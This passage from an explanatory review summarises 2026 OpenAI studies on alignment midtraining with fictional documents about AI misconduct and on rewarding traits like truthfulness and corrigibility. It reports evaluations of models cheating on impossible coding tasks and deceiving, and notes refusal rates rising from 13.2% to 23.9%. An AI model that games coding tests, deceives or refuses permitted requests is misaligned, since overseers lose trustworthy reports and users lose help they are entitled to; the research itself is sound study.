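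Random guessing would score 50% on such questions, and the model with bad examples scored close to that, so it is hard to tell whether it had learned to expect bad behaviour or was inconsistent. The good documents also often described an AI system considering the bad action and rejecting it, so a model trained on them also learned about bad behaviour.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the good documents, another on the same amount of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, which included no safety training.

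On the two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On most tests with ordinary conversations, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy trained on bad documents did better than the one trained on good ones. On tasks where the model acted with some independence, all three copies had similar average scores.

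OpenAI suggests that either kind of document about AI misconduct may make the subject more prominent to the model, which could help later training. The study had no filtered version, so it doesn't test whether adding documents works better than removing them. It shows, however, that the advantage of good examples can disappear in situations unlike those in the documents.

The kind of document may also matter. OpenAI used only fictional scenarios and suggests trying documents that explain a model's specification, like the constitution documents in *Teaching Claude Why*.

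### Rewarding beneficial traits

OpenAI found broader improvements when it rewarded good conduct during reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations designed to test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. The comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the usual data.

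The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, which covered deception, cheating on coding tasks, safety and health advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

To test whether the new conversations alone were responsible, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The good behaviour also carried over from one subject to another. When a model received the new reward only in health conversations, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14% to 40%.

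Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But in cases where neither model refused, the model trained on beneficial traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The reward used scoring criteria specific to each conversation, which described both what a good response should do and which failures it should avoid. In one conversation, the user couldn't find a medical study that the assistant had cited, and the criteria included clearly withdrawing the claim and not inventing citations. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not train a version on the failures alone, so the study cannot show which kind of criteria had more effect.

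One of their examples shows why the description of a good response can matter. A user planned to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, while home alone and asked only for calming films. The comparison model recommended five films and suggested checking in with someone if the user felt rough. The model trained on beneficial traits warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urged the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist about reducing the dose safely, then recommended films. The comparison model's reply contains no dangerous instructions, so a penalty limited to harmful content would not have changed it.
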